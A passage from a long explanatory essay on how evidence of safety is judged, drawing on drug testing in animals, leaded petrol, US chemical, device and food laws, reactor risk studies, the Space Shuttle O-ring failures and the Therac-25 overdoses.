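| No harm in rats | 50 drugs | 97 drugs |

Of the 282 drugs that caused harm in at least one species, tests on rats alone would have missed 18%, and tests on rabbits alone 24%. So although rabbits were the better test animal for thalidomide, they are not better in general. Kim and Scialli had questioned whether routinely adding a second species improves testing, and suggested that studying one species in more depth might be better. The comparison supports using two species, but it cannot show how many drugs pass both tests and still harm people.

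The current international guidance, ICH S5(R3), recommends testing most conventional drugs in two species, typically a rodent and the rabbit. The FDA's version, *S5(R3) Detection of Reproductive and Developmental Toxicity for Human Pharmaceuticals* (2021), explains that rabbit studies have revealed human hazards that rodent studies missed. It also warns that raising a dose has little value if the level in the blood does not rise, which is the mistake Grünenthal made with its mice. The guidance is not legally binding. A second species may be unnecessary if the first shows clear harm at human levels of exposure, and suitable laboratory assays can sometimes replace animal studies.

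Grünenthal's first failure was not asking whether thalidomide was safe in pregnancy. Before the launch, nobody had given the drug to a pregnant rat. Later rat experiments did not reproduce the deformities, which was partly why Josef Warkany, a leading expert on birth defects, still doubted in April 1962 that thalidomide was responsible. If Grünenthal had run only a rat test in 1956, it might have gained a clean result to advertise. Kelsey did not have to know which animal to trust before asking Merrell for evidence that the drug was safe throughout pregnancy, and the company had none.

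## Laws that count missing evidence of harm as safety

Frances Kelsey could keep thalidomide off the American market without proving it dangerous, because US law required Merrell to show that it was safe. For many other products, US law has put this burden of proof on the regulator, so a product that nobody has tested can stay on sale as if it had passed a safety test.

The burden of proof also affects how much testing companies do. If the government can restrict a product already on sale only by proving harm, the company selling it has little reason to test it unless it fears lawsuits or its customers demand evidence. The company would pay for a test that, at best, lets it go on selling as before and, at worst, may lose it the product. A company that must show safety before selling has to test, though it still has a reason to prefer the easiest test the regulator will accept.

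### Leaded petrol and the Kehoe rule

In 1923 General Motors and Standard Oil introduced petrol containing tetraethyl lead, which stops engines from knocking. The next year, according to Kovarik's *Ethyl-leaded Gasoline*, refinery accidents killed workers, who went violently insane before they died. The companies suspended sales, and the US Surgeon General called a conference in May 1925.

Robert Kehoe, the industry's medical adviser, told the conference that the companies would give up the product if anyone showed that it endangered the public, but that opinions were not enough. Nriagu (1998), in *Clair Patterson and Robert Kehoe's Paradigm of "Show Me the Data"*, argues that this position set a precedent for letting the lead industry regulate itself. Under Kehoe's rule, the product stayed on sale while researchers looked for evidence of harm, and the industry paid for most of that research.

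The Surgeon General's committee had about seven months to investigate leaded petrol. It examined 252 men, including drivers and garage workers, and found no definite case of poisoning. Even if all 252 had used the fuel, this result could rule out only poisoning rates above about 1 in 84, by the rule of three. Across the US population, that rate would have meant more than a million people poisoned. Nobody had used the fuel for more than about two years. The committee warned that longer and wider use might produce chronic disease, and asked for the studies to continue. The government left them to the industry, which founded a laboratory for Kehoe at the University of Cincinnati.

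Kehoe found lead in people who did not work with it and concluded that the body copes with a normal amount. In 1965 the geochemist Clair Patterson, an expert in measuring traces of lead, replied that normal amounts were far above natural ones because industry had contaminated everyone. If so, Kehoe had been comparing contaminated people with each other. Patterson wrote that the average American was suffering "severe chronic lead insult", according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *50 years ago Building the case against lead*.

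Needleman (1998) estimates in *Clair Patterson and Robert Kehoe* that it took two years to put lead into petrol and about 60 to take it out. Between 1976 and 1980 the amount of lead in American petrol fell by about half, and a national health survey found that average blood lead fell by 37%. The United States banned leaded petrol for road vehicles in 1996.

### The Toxic Substances Control Act

Congress passed the Toxic Substances Control Act in 1976 so that the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) could obtain information about industrial chemicals and restrict dangerous ones. Some 62,000 chemicals were already in use when the agency began its reviews in 1979, and they stayed on sale. To make a company test a chemical, the EPA had to find that existing data were insufficient. It also had to find either that the chemical might pose an unreasonable risk, or that companies made a lot of it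 and many people or much of the environment might be exposed. The agency often could not make these findings because it lacked the data that testing would have provided.

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined the results in *Chemical Regulation* (2005). The EPA took two to ten years to finish a rule requiring tests, and had required them for fewer than 200 of the original 62,000 chemicals. In 1998 the EPA looked for published data on 2,863 chemicals that companies made or imported in quantities above a million pounds a year. About 7% had results for all six basic measures of toxicity and environmental behaviour, and 43% had none.

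Companies had to give the EPA 90 days' notice before making a new chemical, but they did not have to test it. Tests could take over a year and cost hundreds of thousands of dollars, and only about 15% of notices included any health or safety results. A company had to report a substantial risk as soon as it discovered one, so it could avoid having to report by not testing.

When it had no test results, the EPA estimated a new chemical's toxicity from molecules with similar structures. In one study of polymers, its models predicted toxicity to trout very accurately but were wrong about the growth of algae in about a quarter of cases. The agency thought its models usually erred on the side of caution. Its reviews led to restrictions, withdrawals or other action on more than 3,500 of 32,000 new chemicals.

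The EPA's attempt to ban asbestos, which causes lung cancer, shows how much evidence a ban required. After ten years of work and a review of more than 100 health studies, the agency banned almost all asbestos products in 1989. Manufacturers sued, and a federal appeals court overturned most of the ban in *Corrosion Proof Fittings v. EPA* (1991). The court held, without finding asbestos safe, that the EPA had not shown a ban to be the least burdensome way to control the risk, because the agency had not worked out the costs and benefits of each milder option.

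The court had some reason to worry about cost. The EPA itself estimated that banning asbestos pipe would cost at least $128 million and save three lives over 13 years. But the ruling discouraged the agency from trying to ban other chemicals, most of which it knew far less about. Rothschild (2024) writes that after this defeat, people long regarded the act as a dead letter.

Congress amended the Toxic Substances Control Act in 2016. It dropped the "least burdensome" requirement and let the EPA order tests without first finding a risk. Companies now need a favourable decision from the agency before they make a new chemical, and the agency must review existing chemicals by set deadlines. In 2024 the EPA banned chrysotile, the only form of asbestos that companies still imported.

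The EPA still has too few reviewers. It has missed most of its deadlines since 2016, partly because of poor workforce planning, according to GAO's *EPA Chemical Reviews* (2023). The law may also change again. In August 2026, more than 30 scientists, health professionals and campaigners urged the Senate not to weaken it, according to SEJ's *Scientists Warn Senate TSCA Overhaul Could Put Children At Greater Risk* (2026).

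### Medical devices that resemble earlier ones

Congress began requiring federal review of medical devices in 1976. Makers of the riskiest new devices had to submit evidence of safety and effectiveness, usually including clinical trials. But a maker could avoid this by showing that its device was "substantially equivalent" to one already on the market. Once cleared, that device could serve as the comparison for later ones. Aviation regulators make a related allowance for new versions of an approved aircraft.

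The FDA had never assessed the safety of many of the devices at the start of these chains. In *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996), the Supreme Court observed that a full review took about 1,200 hours, while an equivalence review took about 20 and focused on equivalence rather than safety. Makers therefore had a strong reason to present a new design as a variation on an old one.

In 2005, the FDA cleared the ASR XL, an artificial hip with a metal ball that turned in a metal socket, without a clinical trial. *The 510(k) Ancestry of a Metal-on-Metal Hip* (Ardaugh, Graves and Redberg, 2013) traced its chain of equivalence through 95 earlier devices over more than five decades. The chain included old metal-on-metal hips that surgeons had stopped using because too many failed. A device can closely resemble its immediate predecessor but differ greatly from one ten steps back, and a long chain is no evidence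 of safety if nobody checks how the earlier devices performed.

As the ASR's metal parts rubbed together, they shed particles that damaged the surrounding tissue. National joint replacement registries in Australia and Britain showed that unusually many patients needed a second operation. In the British data, about 13% did within five years. The maker, DePuy, recalled its ASR hips in August 2010, after surgeons had implanted about 93,000 worldwide. In 2016 the FDA barred all total hip replacements of this type from the equivalence route.

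### Food ingredients that makers declare safe

Since 1958, US law has required FDA approval for food additives, except for substances that qualified experts generally recognise as safe. According to the US health department, manufacturers may decide for themselves that an ingredient qualifies for this exception without telling the FDA, which then cannot review it.

Manufacturers sold partially hydrogenated oils, the main source of artificial trans fat, under this exception for decades. In 2013 the FDA estimated that removing them from food could prevent up to 7,000 deaths from heart disease a year, and in 2015 it ruled that experts no longer generally recognised them as safe. The exception gave manufacturers little reason to look for the harm, though testing in 1958 might not have revealed it, since the strongest evidence dates from the 1990s.

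At a Senate hearing in January 2025, Robert F. Kennedy Jr. complained that the exception treats a new chemical as "innocent until proven guilty", according to JD Supra's *FDA's Focus on Self-Affirmed GRAS*. That March, as health secretary, he told the FDA to explore abolishing self-declaration. The agency proposed a milder rule in August 2026, which would require companies to notify the FDA and explain why they consider an ingredient safe. They could still sell the ingredient before sending the notice and throughout a review of up to 360 days, according to DLA Piper's *FDA proposes mandatory GRAS notification program and expanded oversight of food ingredients* (2026). Failing to notify the FDA would not make the ingredient illegal.

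Under the proposed rule, ingredients already on sale would need only a short filing, without safety data at first, according to Beveridge & Diamond's *No More GRAS Self-Affirmations?*. The Center for Science in the Public Interest, a consumer group, called the proposal an important step but objected to this gap (CSPI, 2026). The rule is open for public comment until 9 December 2026, and the law firm Arnall Golden Gregory expects a serious legal challenge (*Self-GRAS No More?*). New York's legislature passed a bill that would have made companies disclose the ingredients they had declared safe, but Governor Kathy Hochul vetoed it in November, according to the Post-Journal's *Hochul vetoes food additive, ingredient disclosure bill* (2026).

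### Europe's rule of "no data, no market"

The European Union's chemicals law, in force since 2007, requires companies that make or import at least a tonne of a chemical a year to register it and supply safety information. They may not sell it otherwise. The law covers old chemicals as well as new ones, although companies had until 2018 to register some of the old ones. By then they had registered more than 20,000 substances.

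Registration is still weak evidence that a chemical is safe. Companies write their own submissions, and the required testing depends on tonnage, so a chemical made in small amounts may have had few tests. The law originally required the European Chemicals Agency to check only 5% of submissions. That share was later raised to 20%, but a company may still register a chemical with poor data that no official has read.

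### What too much caution costs

Delaying a good drug can kill people too. In 1992 Congress let the FDA charge drug companies fees and hire more reviewers, which shortened its reviews. In *Cost-benefit analysis of the FDA*, Philipson and colleagues (2008) estimated that patients gained between 140,000 and 310,000 years of life from the faster approvals and lost at most about 56,000 to drugs later withdrawn for safety reasons. This is good evidence that slow review harms patients, but weaker evidence for relaxing the burden of proof, because companies still had to show that their drugs were safe and effective.

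The history of practolol, a heart drug, shows the risks of both approving a drug and withholding it. William Wardell, an American pharmacologist, estimated that practolol could have saved 10,000 lives a year in the United States, where it was not approved. But in the mid-1970s British doctors found that it had damaged some patients' eyes, blinding a few, and its maker withdrew it from general use. Related drugs without this side effect later proved to save lives after heart attacks, so Americans did lose something by waiting for drugs of this kind, though practolol itself was a poor example.

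Another objection is that nobody can prove a product harmless. If 3,000 patients take a drug and none suffers a particular injury, the rule of three supports a rate below about 1 in 1,000, which could still mean up to about 10,000 injuries among ten million users. A law that required proof of zero risk would therefore ban every product. For food additives, the FDA instead requires a "reasonable certainty" that the intended use is not harmful.

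Strict requirements for new products also protect old ones. Companies withdrew more than 1,600 notices for new chemicals under the US act, sometimes after the EPA had asked for tests. An EPA official told GAO that companies doubted they would recover the cost of testing. Makers of existing chemicals faced no such demand, even if their products were more dangerous. In medicine, the economist Sam Peltzman found that the number of new drugs introduced each year fell by more than half after the 1962 drug amendments, but the decline had begun earlier, so the amendments cannot have caused all of it. Europe reduced the advantage of old chemicals by requiring data on them too.

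Regulators can also spend heavily to prevent very little harm. Nakayama (1992) cites a judge's complaint that one effort had taken $7.6 million and 150 years of staff time to prevent one cancer death every 13 years.

These drawbacks are a reason to match the burden of proof to the product. In *Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?*, Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat (2019) weighed the harm of approving a useless drug against the harm of rejecting a good one. Drug trials normally allow a 2.5% chance that a useless drug will pass. For advanced pancreatic cancer, which kills nearly all patients within five years, they calculated that the best figure was about ten times higher. The case for leniency was much weaker for leaded petrol, because people could not avoid breathing the lead and another fuel additive could have given most of them nearly the same benefit.

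### When no evidence of harm is good news

A lack of evidence of harm, like a passed test, supports safety only if the search would probably have found any harm. For the 43% of high-volume chemicals with no basic data, the lack of evidence gave almost no support for safety. The 1925 study of leaded petrol gave some evidence against frequent, rapid poisoning of drivers. It gave no evidence against slow damage to the general public, because it could not have detected it.

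Joint registries are a better way to find harm that leads to more surgery, because they record nearly every hip replacement and every later operation to replace it. If tens of thousands of patients have had a particular hip for ten years and few have needed another operation, that is strong evidence that the hip lasts, but weaker evidence about side effects that do not lead to surgery. The United States had no national registry when the ASR XL went on sale there, so a lack of reported failures in its first years was much less reassuring than it would have been in Australia, which had one.

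## Numerical risk estimates for reactors and the Space Shuttle

Nuclear regulators and the US space agency, NASA, needed to estimate in advance how often a reactor would melt down or a Space Shuttle would crash. They could not wait to count accidents, the way doctors can count failed artificial hips. One method is probabilistic risk assessment, in which analysts estimate how often each part fails and then calculate how often the failures will combine into an accident.

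Engineers made a serious calculation of reactor risk, but officials presented the result as far more certain than it was. NASA's managers quoted a risk figure for the Shuttle that seems not to have been based on any calculation.

### Fault trees and shared causes

A fault tree is a diagram that starts from an accident and works back to the failures that could cause it. The analyst adds the probabilities of rare failures if any one of them could cause the accident, and multiplies them if they must all happen together. Bell Labs developed the method in 1962 for the US ballistic missile programme, according to *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study* (Wellock, 2021).

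Suppose a reactor has two emergency pumps, either of which can keep it cool, and each fails to start once in 1,000 demands. If they fail independently, both fail together once in a million demands. But suppose a tenth of each pump's failures come from a cause that stops both, such as the loss of a shared power supply. That cause alone disables both pumps once in 10,000 demands, 100 times the rate calculated by assuming independence. A third pump on the same supply would lower the calculated rate to one in a billion, but the true rate would still be about one in 10,000.

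Around 1970, reactor makers and regulators disagreed about how likely a reactor was to fail to shut down when needed. General Electric put the odds at less than one in 400 trillion, while the regulator's staff put the failure rate of shutdown systems at about one in 1,000. A manufacturing defect had already disabled the shutdown relays of a West German reactor. Multiplying the failure rates of separate safeguards easily produces tiny numbers. If five safeguards each failed once in 1,000 demands and were independent, the chance of all five failing together would be even smaller than General Electric's figure.

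A fault tree also covers only the failures the analyst includes. The fault tree for the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, left out software errors.

### The Reactor Safety Study

The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which both promoted and regulated nuclear power in the United States, had a public relations problem because of its own accident studies. A report it published in 1957 estimated that the worst reactor accident could kill 3,400 people, and an unpublished 1965 update raised this to perhaps 45,000. The AEC maintained that such an accident had about a one-in-a-million chance per reactor-year (one reactor running for one year), a figure that came from a poll of experts. A contractor that tried to use the limited operating data could show only that the chance of a major accident was no higher than one in 500 per reactor-year.

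In 1972 the AEC recruited Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, to calculate the probability with fault trees. Nearly 60 experts worked on the study. By the time they finished, Congress had abolished the AEC and given its regulatory work to a new Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which published the results as the *Reactor Safety Study* (1975), also known as WASH-1400.

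The study put the chance of a core melt at about 1 in 20,000 per reactor-year. Wellock, the NRC's historian, writes that the draft figure of 1 in 17,000 surprised even Rasmussen, who had expected about one in a million. Most of the risk came from small leaks of cooling water, human error and failures with a common cause, and less from the large accidents that engineers had designed reactors to withstand.

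The study also concluded that most core melts would harm few people, and its summary compared nuclear power with everyday dangers. The NRC claimed in its press release that other human activities were about 10,000 times more likely to cause fatal accidents, and that a person living near a nuclear plant had a one in five billion chance per year of dying in a reactor accident. The comparison used long accident records for dangers such as air crashes, but relied on a calculation for reactors, which had almost no accident record.

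### The Lewis report

After Congressman Morris Udall complained about the summary, the NRC appointed seven reviewers under the physicist Harold Lewis. In *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (September 1978), Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues praised the fault-tree method but found that the study had "greatly understated" the uncertainty in its results. They could not tell whether the core-melt figure was too high or too low. The study had treated common causes inadequately, which probably made the figure too low, but it had also not accounted for operators' ability to improvise during an accident. The reviewers also doubted the study's conclusion that fires and earthquakes added almost nothing to the risk.

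One reviewer, Frank von Hippel, went further and doubted that the method could give high confidence in a core-melt rate well below the limit that operating experience had already established. Littlewood and Strigini later made much the same objection about aircraft software.

The study's defenders disputed the direction of the error more than its size. Science Applications, Inc.'s *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review of the Reactor Safety Study*, a report for the electricity industry's research institute, argued that the average risk estimate was probably 12 times too high, but that the error bars were 13 times too small.

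On 18 January 1979 the NRC withdrew its endorsement of the summary. In a statement that its chairman, Hendrie (1979), sent to Congress, it said it no longer regarded the overall risk figure as reliable but supported wider use of the method. These positions were consistent, because a fault tree can show which of two weaknesses matters more even when the total is unreliable. The withdrawal had little effect on existing licences. The staff found only three uses of the study that needed reconsideration, according to papers that an NRC lawyer, Stephen Lewis (1979), sent to a licensing appeal board.

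### Three Mile Island

On 26 February 1979, the NRC chairman told a House subcommittee that the safety record of nuclear plants supported the agency's approach. The abstract of *Testimony of Chairman Joseph M. Hendrie* (Hendrie, 1979) gives the operating experience as about 440 reactor-years. By the rule of three, that many reactor-years without a core melt can rule out only rates above about 1 in 150 per reactor-year, so the record was not evidence for a rate as low as 1 in 20,000.

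On 28 March, two months after the NRC's withdrawal, a relief valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania. Cooling water escaped for more than two hours, and part of the core melted. An indicator light showed only that the control system had sent the valve a signal to close, and the operators took it to mean that the valve had closed.

Defenders of the Reactor Safety Study pointed out that it had identified small leaks and human error as major risks. Pigford, a member of the President's Commission that investigated the Three Mile Island accident, argued in *Supplemental View* that analysts had predicted this type of accident. The Commission itself found that the NRC had concentrated on large leaks and paid too little attention to small ones. Lewis and colleagues had made a similar complaint six months before the accident, so the Reactor Safety Study had given regulators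 a useful warning that they neglected.

The study's probabilities are harder to defend. *Evaluation of the Three Mile Island accident in the context of WASH-1400* judged the accident consistent with the study's estimate for a release of that kind. But the release was small, and the accident fits the study's core-melt estimate less well. An estimate of 1 in 20,000 per reactor-year implies only a 2% chance of a core melt in the roughly 400 reactor-years before the accident. This is a reason to doubt the estimate, though one accident cannot settle the matter.

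### Counting core melts

By 2014, the world's commercial reactors had run for about 15,000 reactor-years and had three accidents in which a core melted: Three Mile Island, Chernobyl in 1986 and Fukushima in 2011. Benjamin, Dezfuli and Everett (2014), in *Developing Probabilistic Safety Performance Margins for Unknown and Underappreciated Risks*, used these figures to calculate a rate of one such accident per 5,000 reactor-years, four times the earlier study's estimate. Other ways of counting give different rates.

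| What to count | Core melts | Rate per reactor-year | Chance of at least this many if the true rate is 1 in 20,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every melted reactor, including three at Fukushima | 5 | 1 in 3,000 | 0.1% |
| Every accident | 3 | 1 in 5,000 | 4% |
| Every accident except Chernobyl | 2 | 1 in 7,500 | 17% |
| Fukushima only, as one accident | 1 | 1 in 15,000 | 53% |

The study estimated risk per reactor, so it makes sense to count every reactor. However, the 0.1% assumes that the reactors melted down independently, when a single tsunami had disabled the cooling of all three at Fukushima. Chernobyl could arguably be left out because it was a Soviet design and the study covered American ones.

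Benjamin and colleagues suggest counting only Fukushima when judging how well the study assessed the risks it included. They classify its cause as a known risk, though they acknowledge that others disagree. The study did not account for the poor control-room instruments that contributed to the accident at Three Mile Island, and risk analyses did not yet cover the kind of harmful actions that operators took at Chernobyl. By this count, the study did quite well. But people who live near a reactor face all its risks, including those that analysts leave out, and one could excuse almost any estimate by removing the accidents that its analysts did not foresee.

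The rate was also higher at first, with two of the accidents in the first 4,000 reactor-years. That is 1 in 2,000 per reactor-year, ten times the study's estimate. This may exaggerate the early risk, since any period chosen because it contains two accidents will show a high rate. The study's estimate was probably several times too low, but much more accurate than the one in a million that experts had assumed. For 400 reactors, a rate of 1 in 20,000 means a core melt every 50 years on average, and 1 in 5,000 means one about every 12 years.

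Later studies of individual plants may have been too optimistic for other reasons. The Union of Concerned Scientists, a campaign group, objected that the studies assumed plants complied with every rule and had no design faults. The studies also ignored the danger from used fuel in storage pools.

### Two figures for the Shuttle

*Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle* (1986) reported that estimates of the chance of losing a Shuttle and its crew ranged from about 1 in 100 to 1 in 100,000. The physicist Richard Feynman wrote it while serving on the commission that investigated the loss of the Shuttle Challenger that January. Working engineers gave the higher estimates, and NASA's managers gave the lower ones. At a risk of 1 in 100,000, NASA could launch a Shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one.

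The higher figure was in line with the record of earlier rockets. Louis Ullian, the range safety officer, had found 121 failures in nearly 2,900 flights of solid-fuel rockets, or about 1 in 25. Feynman thought that 1 in 50 was more reasonable for mature designs and that special care might bring the rate below 1 in 100. Each Shuttle flight used two such rockets as boosters, which doubled the risk.

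Managers objected that those rockets had carried no crew. In a 1985 safety document, NASA argued that because the Shuttle did carry one, "the probability of mission success is necessarily very close to 1.0". Feynman could not tell whether this meant that the probability was close to 1 or that it ought to be. In the same document, NASA preferred engineering judgment to numerical probability. It had reason to be wary of calculations, since some of its early ones had given very pessimistic results, according to Paté-Cornell and Dillon (2001).

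Engineers also disagreed with one another about the risk of a main engine failure. Managers again put it at 1 in 100,000. Engineers at Rocketdyne, which made the engines, estimated 1 in 10,000, while those at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center estimated 1 in 300. An independent consultant thought 1 or 2 in 100 reasonable. Feynman's own rough estimate was 1 in 500 per engine per mission. The engines had run for 250,000 seconds in total and failed seriously about 16 times, but only three of those failures came in the second half of that time. He allowed for one more unexpected failure in the next 250,000 seconds, and a mission used each engine for about 500 seconds.

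Before Challenger, the Shuttle had flown 24 times without a loss, which by the rule of three could rule out only risks above about 1 in 8 per flight. By the end of the programme in 2011, it had flown 135 times, and NASA had lost two Shuttles, Challenger and Columbia. The chance of exactly two losses was about 0.24 if the risk per flight was the engineers' 1 in 100, and about 9 in 10 million if it was the managers' 1 in 100,000. By Bayes' rule, someone who began 1,000 to 1 in favour of the managers' figure should have ended about 260 to 1 in favour of the engineers'. The record fits a risk of 1 in 50 just as well as 1 in 100, so it does not show that the engineers' figure was exactly right.

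### How damage became a safety margin

The Shuttle's boosters were built in segments, and two rubber O-rings at each joint were meant to keep the burning gas inside. The designers did not expect hot gas to touch the rings, but after the second flight, in November 1981, engineers found that gas had eroded one to a depth of 0.053 inches. According to the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident, NASA and the boosters' maker, Morton Thiokol, responded to such findings by increasing the amount of damage they considered acceptable.

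After more O-ring erosion in February 1984, Thiokol calculated that gas could remove at most 0.090 inches of a ring. In a laboratory test, a ring with 0.095 inches cut away still held the pressure. NASA approved further flights based on this margin of only about 5%. Feynman examined the formula behind such predictions and found that some of the data points lay at twice the predicted value, so erosion of twice the supposed limit was quite possible.

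Officials also claimed a safety factor of three because the erosion on one flight had reached only a third of the depth at which a ring failed in an experiment. Engineers normally use that term for a structure that can carry three times its expected load. Feynman compared the joint to a new bridge in which a beam cracks a third of the way through under an ordinary load. The bridge has not collapsed, but it has no safety factor, because the design has already failed.

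In April 1985 the primary O-ring in one of the boosters' nozzle joints eroded by 0.171 inches and never sealed. The backup ring held, although gas had eroded it too. Lawrence Mulloy, NASA's manager for the boosters, explained that the 0.090-inch limit on erosion applied only if the primary ring sealed. He placed a formal constraint on further launches, then waived it for every flight that followed, including Challenger's final flight.

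NASA could not count on the backup ring either. Tests had shown that pressure bent the joints between segments, which could leave the backup ring too loose to seal. As with the pumps, one cause could disable both safeguards. In 1982 NASA changed the joint's official classification to reflect this, but managers kept citing the backup as a reason to fly.

NASA's leak test made the O-ring problems worse. Technicians pumped air into the joint to check the seal, and the air blew holes in the putty that shielded the O-rings from hot gas. As NASA raised the test pressure for the nozzle joints from 50 to 100 and then 200 psi, the share of flights with O-ring problems there rose from 12% to 56% and then 88%.

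### The cold launch

Rubber springs back more slowly when it is cold. In a Thiokol test in 1985, a rubber ring at 100°F stayed in contact with a metal surface as the surface moved away. At 75°F the ring lost contact for 2.4 seconds, and at 50°F it was still out of contact after ten minutes. The joints were at about 31°F when Challenger took off on 28 January 1986. Hot gas escaped from one of them, and the Shuttle broke up 73 seconds into the flight, killing all seven people on board.

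At a meeting the night before Challenger's launch, Thiokol first advised against launching below 53°F, the lowest temperature of any earlier flight. Its managers then reversed this advice over their engineers' objections. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident found that the officials who made the final decision did not know about this dispute. Nobody had invited a safety representative to the meeting.

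During the discussions, managers had looked only at the temperatures of the flights with ring damage and had seen no pattern, because some of those flights had been warm. NASA had recovered the boosters from 23 of the 24 earlier flights. Of those 23 flights, the rings between segments were damaged on all four at 63°F or below, but on only three of the 19 at 66°F or above. If temperature made no difference, the chance that the four coldest flights would all be among the seven with damage was about 1 in 250.

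### Normalization of deviance

The sociologist Diane Vaughan, in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), called the gradual acceptance of such damage the "normalization of deviance". Engineers see damage that the design did not predict, investigate it, and find a reason to accept it. When the next flight succeeds, they come to regard the damage as normal. They then judge any worse damage against recent experience instead of the original design.

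It is a mistake to treat each successful flight as strong evidence that the joint is safe. A joint that destroyed one flight in ten would still let the other nine return safely. But a burned O-ring shows that the engineers do not understand how the joint behaves.

Vaughan argued that NASA's managers had mostly followed their own rules and believed that the joint was safe. The commission found that NASA had minimised the problem in briefings. Evidence supports both accounts. NASA used formal reviews to record its reasons for accepting the erosion, which does not look like concealment. But in February 1985 an 18-page analysis that warned about cold reached the top-level review as a one-page chart that did not mention temperature. If Vaughan is right, punishing rule-breakers would not have prevented the accident.

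Feynman found the same drift in the rules for the main engines. NASA originally certified engine parts for only half the time that two samples had run successfully, but it later let some turbine blades run for as long as the earliest cracked blade had. It also counted only a complete fracture as a failure, whereas the FAA counted a crack as one. The flight software showed no such decline. An independent group tried to find faults in each new version, and the programmers took every error it found seriously and investigated it.

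### NASA's estimates in hindsight

*Shuttle Risk Progression* (Hamlin, 2011) used what NASA had learned from 30 years of flights to recalculate the risk at each stage of the programme. Benjamin and colleagues give the result for the first flight as 1 in 12. The news site collectSPACE reports the study's figures slightly differently, as 1 in 9 for each of the first nine flights and 1 in 10 for each of the next 16. If these figures are right, even the engineers' estimate of 1 in 100 was about ten times too low. But at the rates collectSPACE reports, NASA had only about a 7% chance of completing the 24 flights before Challenger without a loss, so either it was lucky or the figures are too high.

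Benjamin and colleagues also estimated that a detailed risk assessment just before Challenger's last flight, using only what NASA then knew, would have put the risk at about a fifth of its true value. That would still have been much more accurate than the managers' guess. The shortfall is similar to the one for reactors, and they attribute both to risks that analysts had missed or underrated. They propose adding a margin for such risks when deciding whether a new system meets its safety target.

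Hamlin found that experience alone barely reduced the Shuttle's risk over the first 25 flights, because NASA had not dealt with the main causes. The redesign after Challenger reduced the risk by about 40%. In the late 1990s it rose by about 80%, after NASA changed how it applied insulating foam to the external fuel tank and more debris began to hit the Shuttle. In 2003, a piece of foam punctured Columbia's wing, and the Shuttle broke up on its return to Earth, killing all seven people on board.

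## Therac-25 and the safety analysis that left out the software

The Therac-25, a computer-controlled radiation therapy machine, gave massive overdoses to six patients between June 1985 and January 1987. Three died from complications of the overdose, though one already had terminal cancer. The machine's maker, the state-owned Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), had estimated its risks with a fault tree, as the Reactor Safety Study did for reactors. The analysis left out software errors, even though the machine relied on software for most of its safety checks.

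### Two kinds of beam

The Therac-25 treated shallow tumours with electrons and deeper ones with X-rays. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) explains how the machine produced both. For electron treatment, magnets spread a weak beam over the treatment area. For X-ray treatment, an electron beam with about 100 times as much current struck a target, which produced X-rays. A cone-shaped filter then evened out the X-rays and absorbed most of them.

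The parts for each mode sat on a turntable, which the computer rotated to move the right ones into the beam's path. A third position held a mirror so the operator could aim with ordinary light, and the beam was supposed to stay off. If the strong beam came on with the turntable in the electron or mirror position, no target or filter was in the way, and a concentrated beam of electrons struck the patient.

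A normal treatment delivered about 200 rads (a rad is a unit of absorbed radiation). Estimates for five of the six overdoses range from 8,000 to 25,000 rads to a small part of the body. About 500 rads to the whole body kills half the people who receive it. The strong beam overloaded the machine's dose meters, which gave a low reading. During one overdose, the screen showed 6 units delivered out of the 202 requested.

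### The error that the Therac-20 had hidden

AECL and a French company, CGR, had built the earlier Therac-20 by adding a computer to a machine that already worked without one. The Therac-20 kept that machine's interlocks, devices that physically prevent a dangerous action whatever the computer commands. For the Therac-25, AECL left out many of these devices, relied on software checks instead, and reused some of the Therac-20's code.

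The Therac-20's clean record made it seem reasonable to leave software out of the Therac-25's safety analysis. According to *Software Assumptions Failure Tolerance* (2016), people assumed the Therac-20's software had no faults because the machine had not failed. But the software contained the same error that later killed two patients in Texas. At the University of Chicago, a Therac-20 blew fuses and tripped breakers up to three times a week whenever a new class of students began using it. After the Texas accidents, the physicist Frank Borger found that the students' unusual ways of editing a prescription triggered the error, and that the protective circuits then kept the beam off. Nobody had reported such shutdowns to the Therac-25's designers.

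The Therac-20's record was good evidence that its software and hardware were safe together, but almost no evidence about the software alone, because the interlocks would have prevented injuries even if the software was faulty. Rocket engineers later had a similar problem with reused software. *Basic requirements for proven-in-use arguments* (2015) describes how the Ariane 5 failed on a 1996 test flight because its control software malfunctioned. Engineers had reused an entire subsystem from the Ariane 4, whose programmers had left some variables unprotected to save computing power.

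### The 1983 safety analysis

AECL analyzed the Therac-25's safety in March 1983, a few months after the machine went on sale. The company assumed that extensive testing had reduced programming errors, and it left any remaining ones out of the analysis. It also assumed that computer errors came only from faulty hardware or random disturbances such as electromagnetic noise.

The fault tree still contained boxes for computer failure. AECL gave "Computer selects wrong energy" a probability of 10⁻¹¹, or one in 100 billion, and "Computer selects wrong mode" a probability of 4 × 10⁻⁹, or one in 250 million. It justified neither figure. If the smaller one was a rate per hour, AECL would have needed about 34 million years of failure-free operation to support it, by the rule of three.

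One person wrote the Therac-25 software over several years and left little documentation. AECL tested it much less than it claimed. The company's quality assurance manager told users that the software had been tested for 2,700 hours, but explained under questioning that he meant 2,700 hours of use. Even with no failures, 2,700 hours of use could rule out only failure rates above about one in 900 hours.

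### Assurances after the first overdoses

On 3 June 1985, a patient in Marietta, Georgia, felt intense heat during treatment and told the technician, "You burned me." The technician replied that this was impossible. Tim Still, the hospital's physicist, asked AECL whether the machine could produce an electron beam without spreading it. Three days later, AECL's engineers told him it could not. Still also raised the matter with colleagues. He said in *FATAL DOSE* (Rose, 1994) that AECL then telephoned him and warned that such talk was libel unless he had proof.

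In July, a Therac-25 in Hamilton, Ontario, stopped five times during one treatment, showing each time that it had delivered no dose. The operator pressed "P" to proceed after each of the first four stops, which was standard practice. Operators were used to interruptions, and a therapist at another clinic reported about 40 dose-rate malfunctions on some days. The operator's manual did not explain the numbered error codes.

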